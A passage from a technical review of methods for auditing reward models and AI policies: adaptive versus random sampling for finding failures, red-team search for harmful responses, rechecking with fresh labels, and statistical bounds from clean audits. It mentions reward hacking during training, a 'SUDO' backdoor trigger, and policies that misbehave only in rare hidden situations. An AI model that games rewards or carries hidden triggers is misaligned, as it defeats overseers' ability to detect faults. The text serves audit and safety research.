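where "judge" is a language model's rating of the harm from 0 to 5 and "score" comes from the reward model. The weights are then rescaled to add up to 1. For example, a component with a weight of 0.05, a harm rating of 5 and a reward score of 20 gets a new weight of 0.065. The reward model's score thus directs the search towards harmful responses that it rates highly. The maximum keeps one component from taking over, and a success also raises the weight of the whole category, so related components get more attention.

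Liang and colleagues tested ARES on a small policy and a strong public reward model, then repaired both using the failures it found. On StrongReject and HarmBench, two collections of harmful requests, the repaired policy responded safely 97% and 95% of the time. With uniform sampling throughout, the figures were 91% and 88%. This supports the adaptive weights, but because it compares only the results of the two repairs, it does not show how many reward-model errors each kind of sampling found.

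The search found a failure in 63.5% of its attempts on the original system and in 4.3% after the repair. Both rates include cases where only the policy failed, and they apply only to the kinds of prompt the components can produce. They also depend on the language model that rated the harm. On 100 responses, three human experts agreed with all of the model's "safe" ratings and 96% of its "unsafe" ones.

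### Errors that high scores don't reveal

A design that favors high scores tends to miss good answers that the reward model underrates. Suppose short, correct answers make up 2% of what the assistant writes, and all of them score in the bottom half. If the company labeled 200 answers chosen uniformly at random, it would have a 2% chance of finding none of these. With the envelope design, that chance would be 22%. If the company labeled only the winners of best-of-100, it would almost never find one.

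Underrated answers do less visible damage than overrated ones. In best-of-n, the customer gets another answer, which may be nearly as good. But if the company filters its training data by score, it throws underrated answers away, and in reinforcement learning the policy learns to avoid them. The low scores that Christian and colleagues found for words about minorities are errors of this kind. Repairs can also create such errors. After the ARES repair, the reward model recognized more requests the assistant should refuse, but its accuracy on harmless requests that only sound dangerous fell from 95.2% to 93.4%.

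An audit based on one optimizer can also miss errors that another would expose. The weight n × uⁿ⁻¹ is never more than n, so best-of-100 can make a type of answer at most 100 times as common. If the assistant makes some mistake once in a million answers, best-of-100 shows it to customers at most once in 10,000 answers. Reinforcement learning has no such limit, and over many steps it can turn a rare mistake into the assistant's usual answer, even if the company rarely saw that mistake among the candidates it scored before training.

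Generating answers with a search or a partly trained policy extends the audit to some of these mistakes. Repeating the audit during training, as Li and colleagues do, covers the ones that the policy has begun to make. The company also has to update the design whenever it retrains the reward model, because answers that used to score low may now score near the top, and the company will have checked very few of them.

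## How often each design finds failures at equal budgets

In a fair comparison, every design gets the same pool of candidates, the same starting points and the same number of labels, and the starting labels count toward the budget. Sharing starting points matters because an adaptive design has a large advantage if its random starting points happen to include a failure.

Many restarts are also necessary. If a design finds a failure in 40% of its runs, an estimate of that rate has a standard error of 15 percentage points with ten runs and 6 points with 64.

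The measure also has to fit the audit's goal. The design that finds the most failures may not give the best estimate of how common they are, as happened in Moss and colleagues' artificial test.

No published study seems to have compared the main kinds of design on a reward model, so the closest evidence comes from world models, which predict the results of actions.

### A test on world models

Shi, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Where World Models Break*, looked for ordinary situations in which a world model's predictions go badly wrong. Their main test used PushT, a simulated task in which an agent pushes a block towards a goal. Each candidate input has six coordinates, which set the starting positions of the agent and the block and the position of the goal. Five values per coordinate give 5⁶ = 15,625 combinations, of which 12,016 remained after the researchers removed those with objects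 too close together.

For each query, they ran the simulator with eight random seeds, compared the model's predictions with what happened, and averaged the four largest errors to get a score. A score of 1.60 or more counts here as a severe failure. A penalty steered the search away from situations where the block hardly moved.

They compared random search, the upper confidence bound (UCB) with a Gaussian process, and their own method, BasinLens. After each query, BasinLens draws up a list of candidates from two sources:

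- the 16 unchecked candidates with the highest UCB
- every valid candidate that differs in exactly one coordinate from one of the four worst inputs so far

It then picks from this list mainly by UCB, with small bonuses for candidates that resemble a bad input or are far from everything already checked. In the medicines audit, the second source would be variants of the worst answers found so far, each with one named factor changed, such as a long, confident, wrong answer translated into Spanish.

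Each method ran 64 times, and all three began each run with the same three random candidates. The table gives the share of runs that found a severe failure.

| Queries | Random | UCB | BasinLens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 1.6% | 9.4% | 6.2% |
| 32 | 4.7% | 23.4% | 20.3% |
| 64 | 10.9% | 40.6% | 54.7% |

The result for random search implies that about 0.18% of the candidates were severe failures, since 1 − (1 − 0.0018)⁶⁴ is about 11%. At that rate, random search would need about 290 queries to find a severe failure as often as UCB does with 64, and about 440 to match BasinLens.

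Shi and colleagues compared the methods at 64 queries with McNemar's test, which uses only the runs where one method succeeded and the other failed. BasinLens alone succeeded in 34 runs and random search alone in 6 (p = 0.000004). In the comparison with UCB, BasinLens alone succeeded in 18 runs and UCB alone in 9 (p = 0.061), so the gap between BasinLens's 54.7% and UCB's 40.6% is not statistically significant at the usual 5% level. Both tests are one-sided, and a two-sided test would double the p-value for UCB to 0.12. Shi and colleagues report no test of UCB against random search, but chance alone would produce a gap as large as 40.6% against 10.9% less than once in a thousand such experiments.

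BasinLens has a clearer advantage on measures that use more of the data. The worst error found in each run averaged 1.572 for BasinLens, 1.547 for UCB and 1.512 for random search (p = 0.0027 for BasinLens against UCB). Success rates averaged over 16 thresholds from 1.50 to 1.65 were 57.2%, 47.4% and 25.5%, respectively (p = 0.004 for the same comparison). With 16 or 32 queries, BasinLens and UCB did not differ significantly on either measure. BasinLens is therefore probably somewhat better than UCB on this grid, but only once it has had enough queries to find something worth expanding.

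### Rechecking the failures

Any search for the largest error favours inputs with unlucky random seeds, so Shi and colleagues remeasured some of the failures on smaller grids of the same task. On a grid with 576 candidates, 128 runs of BasinLens selected 27 different inputs, 24 of which have complete measurements on 16 new seeds. Those 24 inputs had an average error of 1.311, compared with 1.186 for the simulator's default starting position.

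In the supplement, the same figure for the other methods' selections is 1.292 for random search and 1.278 for UCB. The comparison is not strict because the methods selected different numbers of inputs, but most of the apparent differences between them may be small once fresh seeds replace the ones used in the search. The grid was also small enough for 32 random queries to cover 6% of it.

The second check tested whether inputs close to the failures also have high error. On a grid of 3,510 candidates, the researchers took the eight worst inputs that BasinLens had found and moved one coordinate at a time to the next grid value. On fresh seeds, these neighbourhoods had an average error of 1.252, compared with 0.608 around eight inputs with middling scores and 0.546 around eight random ones. Both differences were significant (p < 0.001). A repeat with other seeds gave averages of 0.997, 0.653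 and 0.648, in the same order. Severe failures on this task therefore cluster, which is when a surrogate can help.

### Where the ranking reverses

On a grid where only the agent's start varied, UCB reached the worst 2% of inputs within 32 queries in 87.5% of runs and BasinLens in 86.7%. Changing one coordinate at a time offers little when only one factor varies.

On a grid with 431 combinations of several factors, the adaptive methods led early but then lost their lead. After 8 queries, UCB had reached the worst 5% of inputs in 47.5% of runs, BasinLens in 45.5% and random search in 36.1%. After 32 queries, the figures were 82.8% for random search, 80.3% for BasinLens and 80.1% for UCB, though these later gaps are small enough to be due to chance even with 512 runs. Two variants of BasinLens whose predictors included products of pairs of coordinates reached about 96%, so the standard surrogate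 seems to have represented combinations of factors poorly on this grid.

Failures were also common there. If 5% of inputs count as failures, 32 random queries find at least one about 80% of the time, so a more sophisticated design has little room to do better.

In a maze task with 480 inputs, a simpler confidence-bound rule did worse than random search at every budget from 4 to 32 queries. With 32 queries, it reached the worst 10% of inputs in 99.2% of runs but the five worst inputs in 0.8%. Random search reached those five in 29.7% of runs. The rule had apparently settled in an area that was bad but not the worst. On average, a structured search did better than both at 16 and 32 queries.

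The researchers also ran four small studies on world models for the Atari games Breakout and Pong. The confidence-bound rule had the highest average in three of them and random search in the fourth. Two of the studies had only eight paired runs and the other two had four. With four pairs, the one-sided p-value is 0.0625 even if one method wins every pair, so these studies provide little evidence about which method is better.

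*CADAQUES* (2026), which describes a system for automated experiments, provides another reversal. In ten runs, it did not show that Bayesian optimization with expected improvement beat random search. A one-sided test gave p = 0.92, so the data slightly favor random search. Random search also had the smallest median error, while a strategy that searched locally failed in five of its ten runs. Those runs failed mainly because noise made an early measurement look like the maximum, and the search then concentrated its queries around it.

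### The missing space-filling design

Shi and colleagues did not test a space-filling design. A Latin hypercube would probably have done about as well as random search, because its advantage nearly disappears when a failure requires a particular combination of several factors. Other systems provide only limited evidence on fixed designs.

*Active Learning of Computer Experiment with both Quantitative and Qualitative Inputs* (2025) compared fixed and adaptive designs for finding the minimum of test functions. In one example, adaptive designs with 15 points, six of them chosen adaptively, came close to the true minimum of −1. Across 50 simulations, they consistently found lower values than designs fixed in advance.

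Fixed designs also perform differently from one another. *Coverage-Based Designs Improve Sample Mining and Hyper-Parameter Optimization* (2018) fitted random forests (averages of many decision trees) to two test formulas with three to five inputs. Low-discrepancy sequences did somewhat better than random points with three inputs but got worse as inputs were added. Latin hypercubes and random points both did poorly above three inputs, and a new design optimized for coverage did best. The choice of design also matters for the starting points of an adaptive search. Zhang, Cole and Gramacy found that widely spread starting points can lead to poor estimates of a Gaussian process's length-scale.

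*Risk-Aware Adaptive Evaluation* (Maji and Ghose Chowdhury, 2026) contains the only comparison of even and random spreading on a language-model system. The comparison used 824 recorded trials of a GPT-4o customer-service agent on 70 airline scenarios. Each failure counted for 1 to 5 points, depending on whether the task involved payments or irreversible actions. The even design cycled through the scenarios in a fixed order. The best adaptive design used Thompson sampling. It kept a probability distribution for each scenario's failure rate, drew one value from each, multiplied it by the scenario's points and ran the scenario with the highest result. It also used scenario features to predict which scenarios the agent would fail.

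With 50 trials, the even design collected 24.9% of the points that a search with perfect knowledge could collect, random choice 23.9% and Thompson sampling 86.1%. Part of the difference arose because the even design ran 34.2% of its trials on 24 scenarios that never failed, while Thompson sampling ran only 2.8% of its trials on them. With 700 trials, the even design collected 81.2% of the available points, random choice 82.4% and Thompson sampling 99.7%, because every design had by then used most of the recorded trials.

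However, this measure makes adaptive designs look better than they are. If one scenario fails ten times, all ten failures earn points, but an auditor looking for separate faults would learn little from the last nine. Some of the gain also comes from knowing the points in advance. An adaptive rule that ignored them and followed only observed failure rates collected 66.5% with 50 trials.

### Comparisons on reward models

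Researchers have compared designs on reward models to choose which preference labels to train on, rather than to find failures. *Reviving The Classics* (Shen, Sun and Ton, 2025) tested eight selection rules on two datasets with three language models. Two classical experimental designs, applied to the features in the reward model's last layer, performed best and most consistently.

One of the classical rules they adapted is D-optimal design. Let Φ₁ and Φ₂ be the feature vectors of two responses and p the predicted probability that people prefer the first. Each comparison contributes the matrix

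(Φ₁ − Φ₂)(Φ₁ − Φ₂)ᵀ × p(1 − p),

and the rule picks the batch for which the sum of these matrices has the largest determinant. This favours responses that differ in many ways and whose ranking is uncertain. The factor p(1 − p) is 0.25 when the reward model is undecided but only 0.0475 when p is 95%. If the model confidently prefers a long, wrong answer to a short, correct one, the rule gives that pair less than a fifth of the weight of an undecided pair. A good design for training can therefore neglect the confident errors that an audit is meant to find.

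*Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026) tested selection rules on Anthropic HH in batches of 50 labels, with 50 runs per rule. A D-optimal design that ignored the labels did well early but stopped improving. Sampling the most uncertain pairs started slowly and caught up later. A new rule that combined the two criteria had the highest accuracy throughout. These experiments measured the trained model's accuracy, not the number of errors found, but an audit might show the same pattern, with an even spread more useful at first and adaptive choices more useful later.

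Huang and colleagues also used four older active-testing methods, all with simple surrogates, to estimate average error on the datasets where general-purpose models acted as reward models. With labels for 1% of each dataset, their estimates had a smaller average error than those from random sampling in 8 of the 16 method-dataset pairs. On Jigsaw, a set of online comments, all four methods did worse than random sampling. Adaptive selection without a good surrogate was therefore no more reliable than random sampling.

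### Which labels make a selector trustworthy

A reward model used for best-of-n is a low-compute predictor that picks a winner from many candidates. In *When May a Model Replace the Experiment?*, Ma and Zhao (2026) studied such predictors for engineering and machine-learning design. They asked which labels would produce, on the smallest budget, a predictor whose picks an auditor could certify.

Their test used artificial landscapes with 12,000 candidates. In the hard version, the best candidates formed a plateau with a value of 120, three decoy peaks reached 85 to 95, and six of the eight input variables were irrelevant. The researchers labelled candidates in batches of 100, beginning with a random batch, and fitted a random forest. They compared four policies:

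- uniform: label random candidates
- uncertainty: label the candidates on which the trees of the forest disagree most
- exploit-top: label the candidates with the highest predictions
- hybrid: split each batch between exploit-top and uniform

Each round of a separate audit then compared the forest's top-ranked candidate out of 100 random ones with one fresh candidate. The round counted as an error if the fresh candidate was better by more than 5% of the full range of values. The forest passed if the upper 95% confidence limit on its error rate, multiplied by 100, was no higher than the permitted failure rate. The table shows how many training labels each policy needed for the forest to pass.

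| Permitted failure rate | Uniform | Uncertainty | Hybrid | Exploit-top |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 200 | 200 | 400 | 800 |
| 15% | 200 | 200 | 800 | 1,600 |
| 10% | 400 | 400 | 1,600 | 1,600 |
| 5% | 800 | 800 | 3,200 | 3,200 |

Exploit-top did badly because a trustworthy selector also needs evidence that the other regions are worse, and labels near the predicted maximum don't provide it. On a simpler landscape, some runs concentrated on a decoy and left the true plateau unexplored. The designs differed much less in their combined total of training labels and audit queries than in training labels alone. At the 10% level, the smallest total was 600 labels plus 6,742 audit queries for uniform sampling, and 1,800 labels plus the same number of queries for exploit-top, which is only 16% more.

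Ma and Zhao describe exploit-top as the batch version of standard Bayesian optimization, but it has no uncertainty term, which makes it equivalent to UCB with β = 0. The result is therefore evidence against pure exploitation more than against UCB or expected improvement. The ranking also depended on the landscape. On an easy landscape, all four policies needed a total budget within 2% of that for the audit alone. On a landscape with several nearly equal peaks, no policy passed at any budget, though the audit there is strict enough to reject even a perfect predictor.

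In their second experiment, they started from perfect predictions on the easy landscape and inflated those for up to 20% of the candidates. Inflating them by no more than the audit's tolerance, 5% of the range, did no harm. When inflating them by twice the tolerance made the predictor fail, they tried to repair it by replacing predictions with true values, one at a time. When they corrected the highest predictions first, the predictor passed again after 50 to 530 corrections. When they corrected predictions in random order, it still failed in every case after 6,400.

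This is because 6,400 random corrections still leave about 47% of the inflated predictions in place, and these keep getting selected from sets of 100 candidates. Targeted corrections start with the candidates most likely to be selected. When the goal is to repair selection, this supports checking a reward model's high-scoring answers first, as Fitas's designs for best-of-n also do. However, these experiments used noise-free labels, only three runs per setting, and no reward model.

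### The reported comparisons

The table lists the main comparisons, with results in the same order as the designs. The measures differ too much for comparisons between rows.

| Source | System tested | Designs compared | Budget | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shi and colleagues | World model, 12,016 inputs | Random, UCB, BasinLens | 64 queries | Runs with a severe failure | 10.9%, 40.6%, 54.7% |
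| Shi and colleagues | World model, one factor | UCB, BasinLens | 32 queries | Runs reaching the worst 2% | 87.5%, 86.7% |
| Shi and colleagues | World model, 431 combinations | Random, UCB, BasinLens | 32 queries | Runs reaching the worst 5% | 82.8%, 80.1%, 80.3% |
| Shi and colleagues | World model, maze | Random, confidence bound, structured | 16 queries | Average worst error | 4.94, 4.04, 5.11 |
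| Shi and colleagues | World models, Atari | Random, confidence bound, structured | 6 or 16 queries | Average worst error | Confidence bound led in three studies, random in one |
| Maji and Ghose Chowdhury | Airline agent | Random, even, Thompson sampling | 50 trials | Share of available failure points | 23.9%, 24.9%, 86.1% |
| Moss and colleagues | Artificial problem, two inputs | Random, Latin hypercube, Sobol, adaptive | 999 checks | Error in failure probability | 26%, 45%, 51%, 0.7% |
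| Lee and colleagues | Chatbot, Bloom pool | Random, Bayesian optimization | 20,000 queries | Offensive replies | 0.8%, 10.3% |
| Huang and colleagues | General models as reward models | Random, four active-testing methods | 1% of labels | Error in failure rate | Active testing better in 8 of 16 cases |
| Fitas | Generated programs, 8-billion-parameter model | Uniform, envelope | 500 labels | Largest error in best-of-n accuracy | 0.143, 0.060 |
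| Li and colleagues | Policy in training | Random groups, fewest passes first | Up to 33% of passing responses | Hacks in the last ten steps | 36.3% to 51.7%, 0.0% to 0.2% |
| Ma and Zhao | Artificial landscape | Uniform, uncertainty, hybrid, exploit-top | Up to 3,200 labels | Labels needed at the 10% level | 400, 400, 1,600, 1,600 |

### What seems to decide the ranking

Whether any design can beat random sampling depends mostly on how rare the fault is. With 200 labels, random sampling already finds a fault in 1% of the medicines company's traffic most of the time, so an adaptive design can hardly improve the chance of finding a first example. It can improve that chance much more when the fault is in only 0.1% of traffic.

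The gain from an adaptive design then depends on whether errors are larger than usual near the fault. In PushT, errors near a severe failure were about twice as large as elsewhere, so moderate errors could guide the search to worse ones. With the medicines fault, the error stays at 0.5 until length, confidence and a wrong dose coincide, so a search that changes one factor at a time finds nothing unusual until the last change. An adaptive design would help the company mainly after the first discovery, by showing how far the fault extends. For a fault like the "SUDO" trigger, it would do no better than random search unless someone had put the word in the pool.

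Shi and colleagues suggest that changing one coordinate at a time works best when the coordinates have distinct meanings and interact. They caution that the model, task and error measure all changed between their studies, so they can't isolate the cause. If they are right, this kind of search would work much better on named factors than on the coordinates of an embedding.

The size of the advantage probably does not carry over to reward models. A simulator gives the correct outcome for each seed, while pharmacists disagree and make mistakes. Six coordinates also describe a PushT input completely, but no short list of factors can completely describe a text. An auditor of a reward model, however, can score the whole pool before buying any labels, and none of the designs in the PushT test had comparable information.

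A direct test would need few new labels. Researchers could take a public set of responses with human ratings, score all of them with a reward model, and hide the ratings. They would then use each design to select 200 responses and reveal the ratings for those. They could repeat this hundreds of times from different starting points with little extra effort. Maji and Ghose Chowdhury used recorded trials in the same way.

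## What a found failure and a clean audit each prove

Whichever design the medicines company uses, a high recorded error may be a rating mistake, and the audit may find no failures only because it tested the wrong inputs.

### Why the largest reading is too high

Suppose the company checks 64 inputs on which the reward model makes no error, and the labels have normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 0.1. Every recorded error is then noise, and the company looks first at the largest. *Decision System Engineering* (2026) gives the average excess of the largest recorded error over the true error as the noise's standard deviation times m, where m is the average maximum of the same number of draws from a standard normal distribution. For 64 draws, m is 2.34, so the largest recorded error averages about 0.23 even though every true error is zero.

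One name for the effect comes from *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006). In their example, quoted in the wiki entry *Optimizer's curse*, the best of three worthless options appears to be worth 0.85 when the noise is 1. As the number of draws increases, m grows slowly, from 1.03 for four draws to 1.77 for 16 and 2.75 for 200. It never exceeds √(2 ln N) for N draws, and *Harness Evolution Hits a Ceiling* (2026) uses this bound to decide when to measure a selected result again.

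If the true errors also differ, part of the excess is real. Let λ be the share of the variance in recorded errors that comes from true differences. When both the true errors and the noise are normal, the top input's true error exceeds the average by λ times the recorded excess. If each has a standard deviation of 1, λ is 0.5. The highest of 64 readings is then about 3.3 above the average, but its true error is only about 1.7 above.

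When faults are rare and severe, errors don't follow a normal distribution, and the size of the reading matters a great deal. Suppose again that 1% of answers have an error of 6, the rest have an error of 0.5, and the marks have noise of one point. A recorded error of 6 is almost certainly real. A recorded error of 3.2, just above the threshold of 3, has less than a 1% chance of coming from an answer whose true error is 6.

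*The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (Hu and Tang, 2026) measured how much scores were inflated when language models rewrote their own instructions and kept any rewrite that scored better on a small test set. When the models reused the same 16 questions, their final score on those questions was 13 to 20 percentage points higher than their accuracy on other questions. With 256 questions, the gap was 1 to 5 points.

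A surrogate can have the same problem. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (2026) proves, for a constructed example, that a fitted model overstates the value of the decisions it rates best. The company therefore shouldn't report the surrogate's highest prediction as the size of the worst error.

### Rechecking with fresh labels

The remedy is to separate the search from the measurement:

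1. Stop the search and list the inputs to recheck before collecting any new labels.
2. Mix these inputs with some ordinary ones, and give them to pharmacists who have not seen the first marks.
3. Estimate each error from the fresh labels alone.
4. Label some neighbours of each confirmed failure.

The third step deliberately discards the original labels, because averaging an inflated reading with one fresh label would keep half of the inflation. In Hu and Tang's experiments, scoring the first and last instructions on 64 questions not used for selection removed the average bias, although single estimates were still off by about 6 points.

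Confirming a severe fault takes few labels. A fresh label shows an error above 3 only 0.6% of the time for an ordinary answer with a true error of 0.5, and an error below 3 only 0.1% of the time for an answer with a true error of 6. If the company rechecks ten ordinary answers once each, there is a 6% chance that at least one looks like a failure again. Averaging two fresh labels per answer cuts this chance to 0.2% and uses 20 of the 200 labels.

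The neighbours show whether the failure extends across a region, as they did in the PushT test. For text, the company can create neighbours by changing the dose, tone or length one at a time. It should choose these edits before seeing the new labels, or it will be searching for high readings again.

### Bad labels and honest disagreement

Fresh labels remove random mistakes, but two pharmacists can share a misconception, and some questions have no single right answer. Searching for failures also turns up bad labels, because they look like reward model errors. If the pharmacists badly misjudge 2% of answers and the reward model is badly wrong about 1%, roughly two-thirds of the large recorded errors are the pharmacists' mistakes.

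Guo (2026), in *Hard or Mislabeled?*, measured this for image classifiers, using 50,000 images that people had since relabelled. About 11.1% of all the images had a wrong label, compared with 61% of those that all 66 classifiers got "wrong". Another 26% of that second group had a correct label but showed several labelled objects. Only 11% were correctly labelled pictures of one object that no classifier could name, which is what a search for hard cases is meant to find.

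Reward-model benchmarks have similar problems. In *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, Land and Bikel (2026) flagged questions on which stronger models were less likely to agree with the official answer. They flagged 21% of the precise-instruction questions they examined in RewardBench 2 and 32% of the hard chat questions in RM-Bench, but at most 3% of RM-Bench's mathematics questions. A language model that reviewed the evidence judged 81% of all flagged items mislabelled or subjective, compared with 3% of unflagged ones. This reviewer may share the other models' mistakes, and strong models sometimes agree on a tempting wrong answer, so Land and Bikel treat the flags as a list of questions to review.

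Some of the bad labels came from how the benchmarks were built. RM-Bench, for example, may pair a correct answer that was forced to be brief with a detailed answer that has an inserted flaw, and the detailed answer can still be better overall.

*A Systematic Analysis of Base Model Choice for Reward Modeling* (2025), however, found little sign of bad labels among apparent failures. Three doctoral students relabelled 50 of the examples that the paper's ten best models most often got wrong on the original RewardBench, and their majority vote matched the official label 98% of the time. The share of bad labels among apparent failures probably varies widely between datasets, so the company has to measure it in its own data.

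A bad label can also hide an error. Land and Bikel found that one reward model, Skywork-Reward V2 Llama 8B, matched 78% of the flagged labels, while its peers matched 38%. They suggest it may have been trained on overlapping data or tuned too closely to the benchmarks. Where the model matches a wrong label, the audit error is zero. If the company corrects only the labels that show large errors, it will underestimate the average error, so it should also relabel a random sample of the other answers.

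Honest disagreement needs different treatment from labelling noise. *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (2025) treats disagreement caused by inattention or unclear instructions as noise, and disagreement caused by people's beliefs and experiences as information. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Diverging Preferences*, found that annotators disagreed about which response was better in 39% of the pairs in one dataset and 24% in another. Of the disagreements they analysed, 38% in the first dataset and 44% in the second involved differing tastes in length, while only 14% and 24% involved errors in the responses. Standard reward models favoured one response in disputed pairs almost as strongly as in pairs where people agreed.

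Suppose experts split evenly over a pair of answers and the reward model gives the first answer a 95% chance of winning. The true audit error is |0.95 − 0.5| = 0.45. But if the company asks only one expert, it records an error of 0.05 or 0.95, depending on which answer that expert prefers. The company therefore needs several votes on a suspicious pair before it can say whether the reward model has the ranking wrong or is merely overconfident.

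The company can adapt two existing procedures to tell these cases apart. In *Are LLMs Better than Reported?* (2024), two experts labelled each example independently, without seeing the original label or the model's prediction, then discussed their differences and reached agreement in nearly all cases. In *VariErr NLI* (2024), Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues asked annotators to explain each label and later to judge whether the labels and explanations were valid. According to *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026), this second round was blinded and took place two months later.

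For the company, two new pharmacists would mark each suspicious answer and write down their reasons. If both support the first mark, the reward model is wrong. If they agree on a different mark, the first mark was wrong. If they still differ after discussion and each accepts the other's reasons as valid, the company should report the answer as disputed and not count it as an error.

### Zero failures in random draws

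If a share p of inputs fail, n independent random draws are all clean with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The larger p is, the less likely a clean result becomes. To find the largest p that still gives a clean result at least 5% of the time, set the probability to 0.05 and solve:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

For n = 300, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is 0.99%. The company's 200 labels would give 1.5%, and 3/n is a good approximation for both. According to *R-BED* (2026), it takes 29 clean trials to bring the bound below 10% and 2,995 to bring it below 0.1%. The 95% confidence means that if the true failure rate were above the bound, a clean audit would happen less than 5% of the time.

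A clean audit is strong evidence against common failures but weak evidence against rare ones. In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) compares pairs of possible failure rates after 520 clean trials. The result favours a rate of 0.5% over 1% by a factor of about 14, but favours 0.05% over 0.1% by a factor of only 1.3.

The formula assumes independent draws, but if the company checks ten answers to each of 20 questions, the answers to one question probably tend to fail together. To correct for this, Kaur divides n by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of answers per question and ρ is the correlation between their results. With ρ = 0.1, the 200 labels are equivalent to about 105 independent ones, and the bound rises from 1.5% to roughly 2.8%. If the pharmacists overlook a fifth of the faulty answers, the original 1.5% bound also rises, to 1.9%.

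The bound also covers only the distribution that the company sampled. Kaur points out that a clean test on one distribution puts no limit on failures under another unless some assumption links the two. Best-of-n with a fixed assistant does provide a link, but the resulting limit is weak. If the company draws 200 answers from the assistant's ordinary output and finds no faults, up to 1.5% of that output could still be faulty, and the faulty answers could all score highest. Best-of-100 would then deliver a faulty answer with probability 1 − (1 − 0.015)¹⁰⁰, or about 78%. To bound the failure rate of best-of-100, the company has to sample the answers that this procedure selects.

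If a random audit finds failures, the company may want to know how many other kinds remain. A classical method estimates the chance that the next input shows a new kind of failure by dividing the number of kinds seen exactly once by the number of draws. With two such kinds in 200 draws, the estimate is 1%. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) develops an upper bound on this chance that remains valid whenever the auditor decides to stop. The bound was also designed for random draws, and the paper's tests sampled recorded sessions independently.

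### Clean results from other designs

A space-filling design has no equivalent of (1 − p)ⁿ. An 8 × 8 grid always checks the same 64 points, so a fault between them goes unseen however many times the company repeats the audit. Such a fault could cover 99% of the square if it left a tiny gap around each grid point. The smoothness guarantee rules this out only if the company knows how fast the error can change.

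In an adaptive audit, 200 clean labels may come from 200 similar answers. Kaur counts a whole adaptive search as one trial. What a clean search proves then depends on two rates: how often the search reports a failure when the reward model has a fault (q₁), and how often it reports one when the model is acceptable (q₀). A clean result multiplies the odds of a fault by

(1 − q₁)/(1 − q₀).

With q₁ = 90% and q₀ = 10%, the odds fall by a factor of nine. If q₀ is 85% instead, they fall by only a third, because the search would nearly always have reported something anyway.

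The company could estimate q₁ by training copies of its reward model with planted faults and running the same search on each. The estimate would apply only to faults as easy to find as the planted ones. In the PushT test, BasinLens missed the severe failures in 45% of its 64-query runs, so one clean run would at best have roughly halved the odds that such failures existed.

### An honest average from an adaptive audit

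An adaptive audit can still give an unbiased estimate of the average error if the company picks inputs at random with known probabilities and corrects for them with weights like those in active testing. The company records the probability q of each pick, and a pick with error g from a pool of N inputs gives the estimate g/(N × q).

Suppose a pool of four answers has a true average error of 2. The surrogate flags answer A as likely to have a large error, so the company gives A a 70% chance of being selected for the audit.

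| Answer | Error | Chance of selection | Estimate if picked |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | 70% | 2.14 |
| B | 1 | 10% | 2.50 |
| C | 0.5 | 10% | 1.25 |
| D | 0.5 | 10% | 1.25 |

Without weights, the recorded error averages 0.7 × 6 + 0.1 × (1 + 0.5 + 0.5) = 4.4, more than twice the true value. With weights, the average is 0.7 × 2.14 + 0.1 × (2.50 + 1.25 + 1.25) = 2.0. The weighted average equals the true value for any set of nonzero chances, since each answer contributes q × g/(N × q) = g/N. The chances can change after every label, as long as the company records the chances used for each draw.

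Suppose the surrogate predicts with certainty that B is fine, and the company moves B's 10% chance of being drawn to A. The weighted average becomes (6 + 0.5 + 0.5)/4 = 1.75. It would still be 1.75 if B's error were 9, and nothing in the data would reveal the mistake. Giving B a tiny chance of being drawn is little better. If B had an error of 9 and a 0.1% chance, the estimate would usually be too low, but on the rare draw of B it would be 2,250.

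A simple safeguard is to pick an input uniformly at random 20% of the time and follow the surrogate otherwise. Every input then has at least a 0.2/N chance of being picked, and no weight exceeds 5. Expected improvement, UCB and the straddle score need this kind of change before weighting can work, because they always pick the top candidate and every other input has no chance of being picked.

The example allows the same answer to come up twice. To avoid paying for repeats, Berrada and colleagues use an estimator called LURE, which gives the m-th of M labels the weight

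1 + (N − M)/(N − m) × (1/((N − m + 1) × q) − 1),

where q is the chance of that pick among the inputs still unlabelled. The estimate is the average of the weighted errors. Berrada and colleagues also estimate its uncertainty by repeatedly resampling the weighted errors. Their approximate 95% intervals for the estimate's mean squared error contained the true value 88% of the time.

If all 200 labels in an adaptive audit are clean, the weighted failure rate and its apparent uncertainty are both zero, whatever the weights, so weighting can't show how high the true failure rate might be. The company can use the uniform picks instead. If it set aside exactly 40 labels for them, drawn independently from the whole pool, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is 1 − 0.05^(1/40), or 7.2%.

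### Faults that no design finds quickly

For some faults, an auditor using even the best adaptive design has to check nearly everything. Shihab, Akter and Sharma (2026) prove this for policies in *Auditing Near-Optimal Policies Can Be Exponentially Hard*. Many policies can earn almost the same reward while behaving differently in rare situations, and the auditor has to work out which one a developer has deployed. With each query, the auditor picks a situation and learns exactly what the policy would do there.

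In their hidden-branch example, an agent starts at a junction and moves at random into one of M corridors. Every action earns the same reward, so all the policies are optimal. Policy 1 behaves oddly only in corridor 1, policy 2 only in corridor 2, and so on. After n queries in different corridors, the auditor has found the odd one with probability n/M. Otherwise, M − n corridors remain and the auditor has to guess. The total chance of success is

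n/M + (M − n)/M × 1/(M − n) = (n + 1)/M.

With 1,024 corridors, a 90% chance of success takes 921 queries. Numbering the corridors takes ten binary digits, and each extra digit doubles the number of queries, so the difficulty grows exponentially with the number of digits.

The theorem holds only if the policies differ enough in their overall behaviour to count as distinct and each query can single out at most a few of them. If each query can single out at most b policies, the chance of success is at most (nb + 1)/M.

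A control case shows what happens when the second part fails. An agent crosses an 8 × 8 grid by one of the 3,432 shortest routes. The auditor asks for the first move, follows it, and asks for the next. The first answer eliminates half of the routes, and after 14 queries the auditor knows the whole route.

The hidden case is much harder to detect when the policy behaves randomly. If the policy chooses an action 50% of the time in ordinary situations and 52% of the time in one of 64 suspect situations, detecting the difference takes on the order of 160,000 observations. Shihab and colleagues also prove that a strong enough penalty for departing from a reference policy removes the problem, because the remaining near-optimal policies all behave alike, but the auditor must be able to trust that reference.

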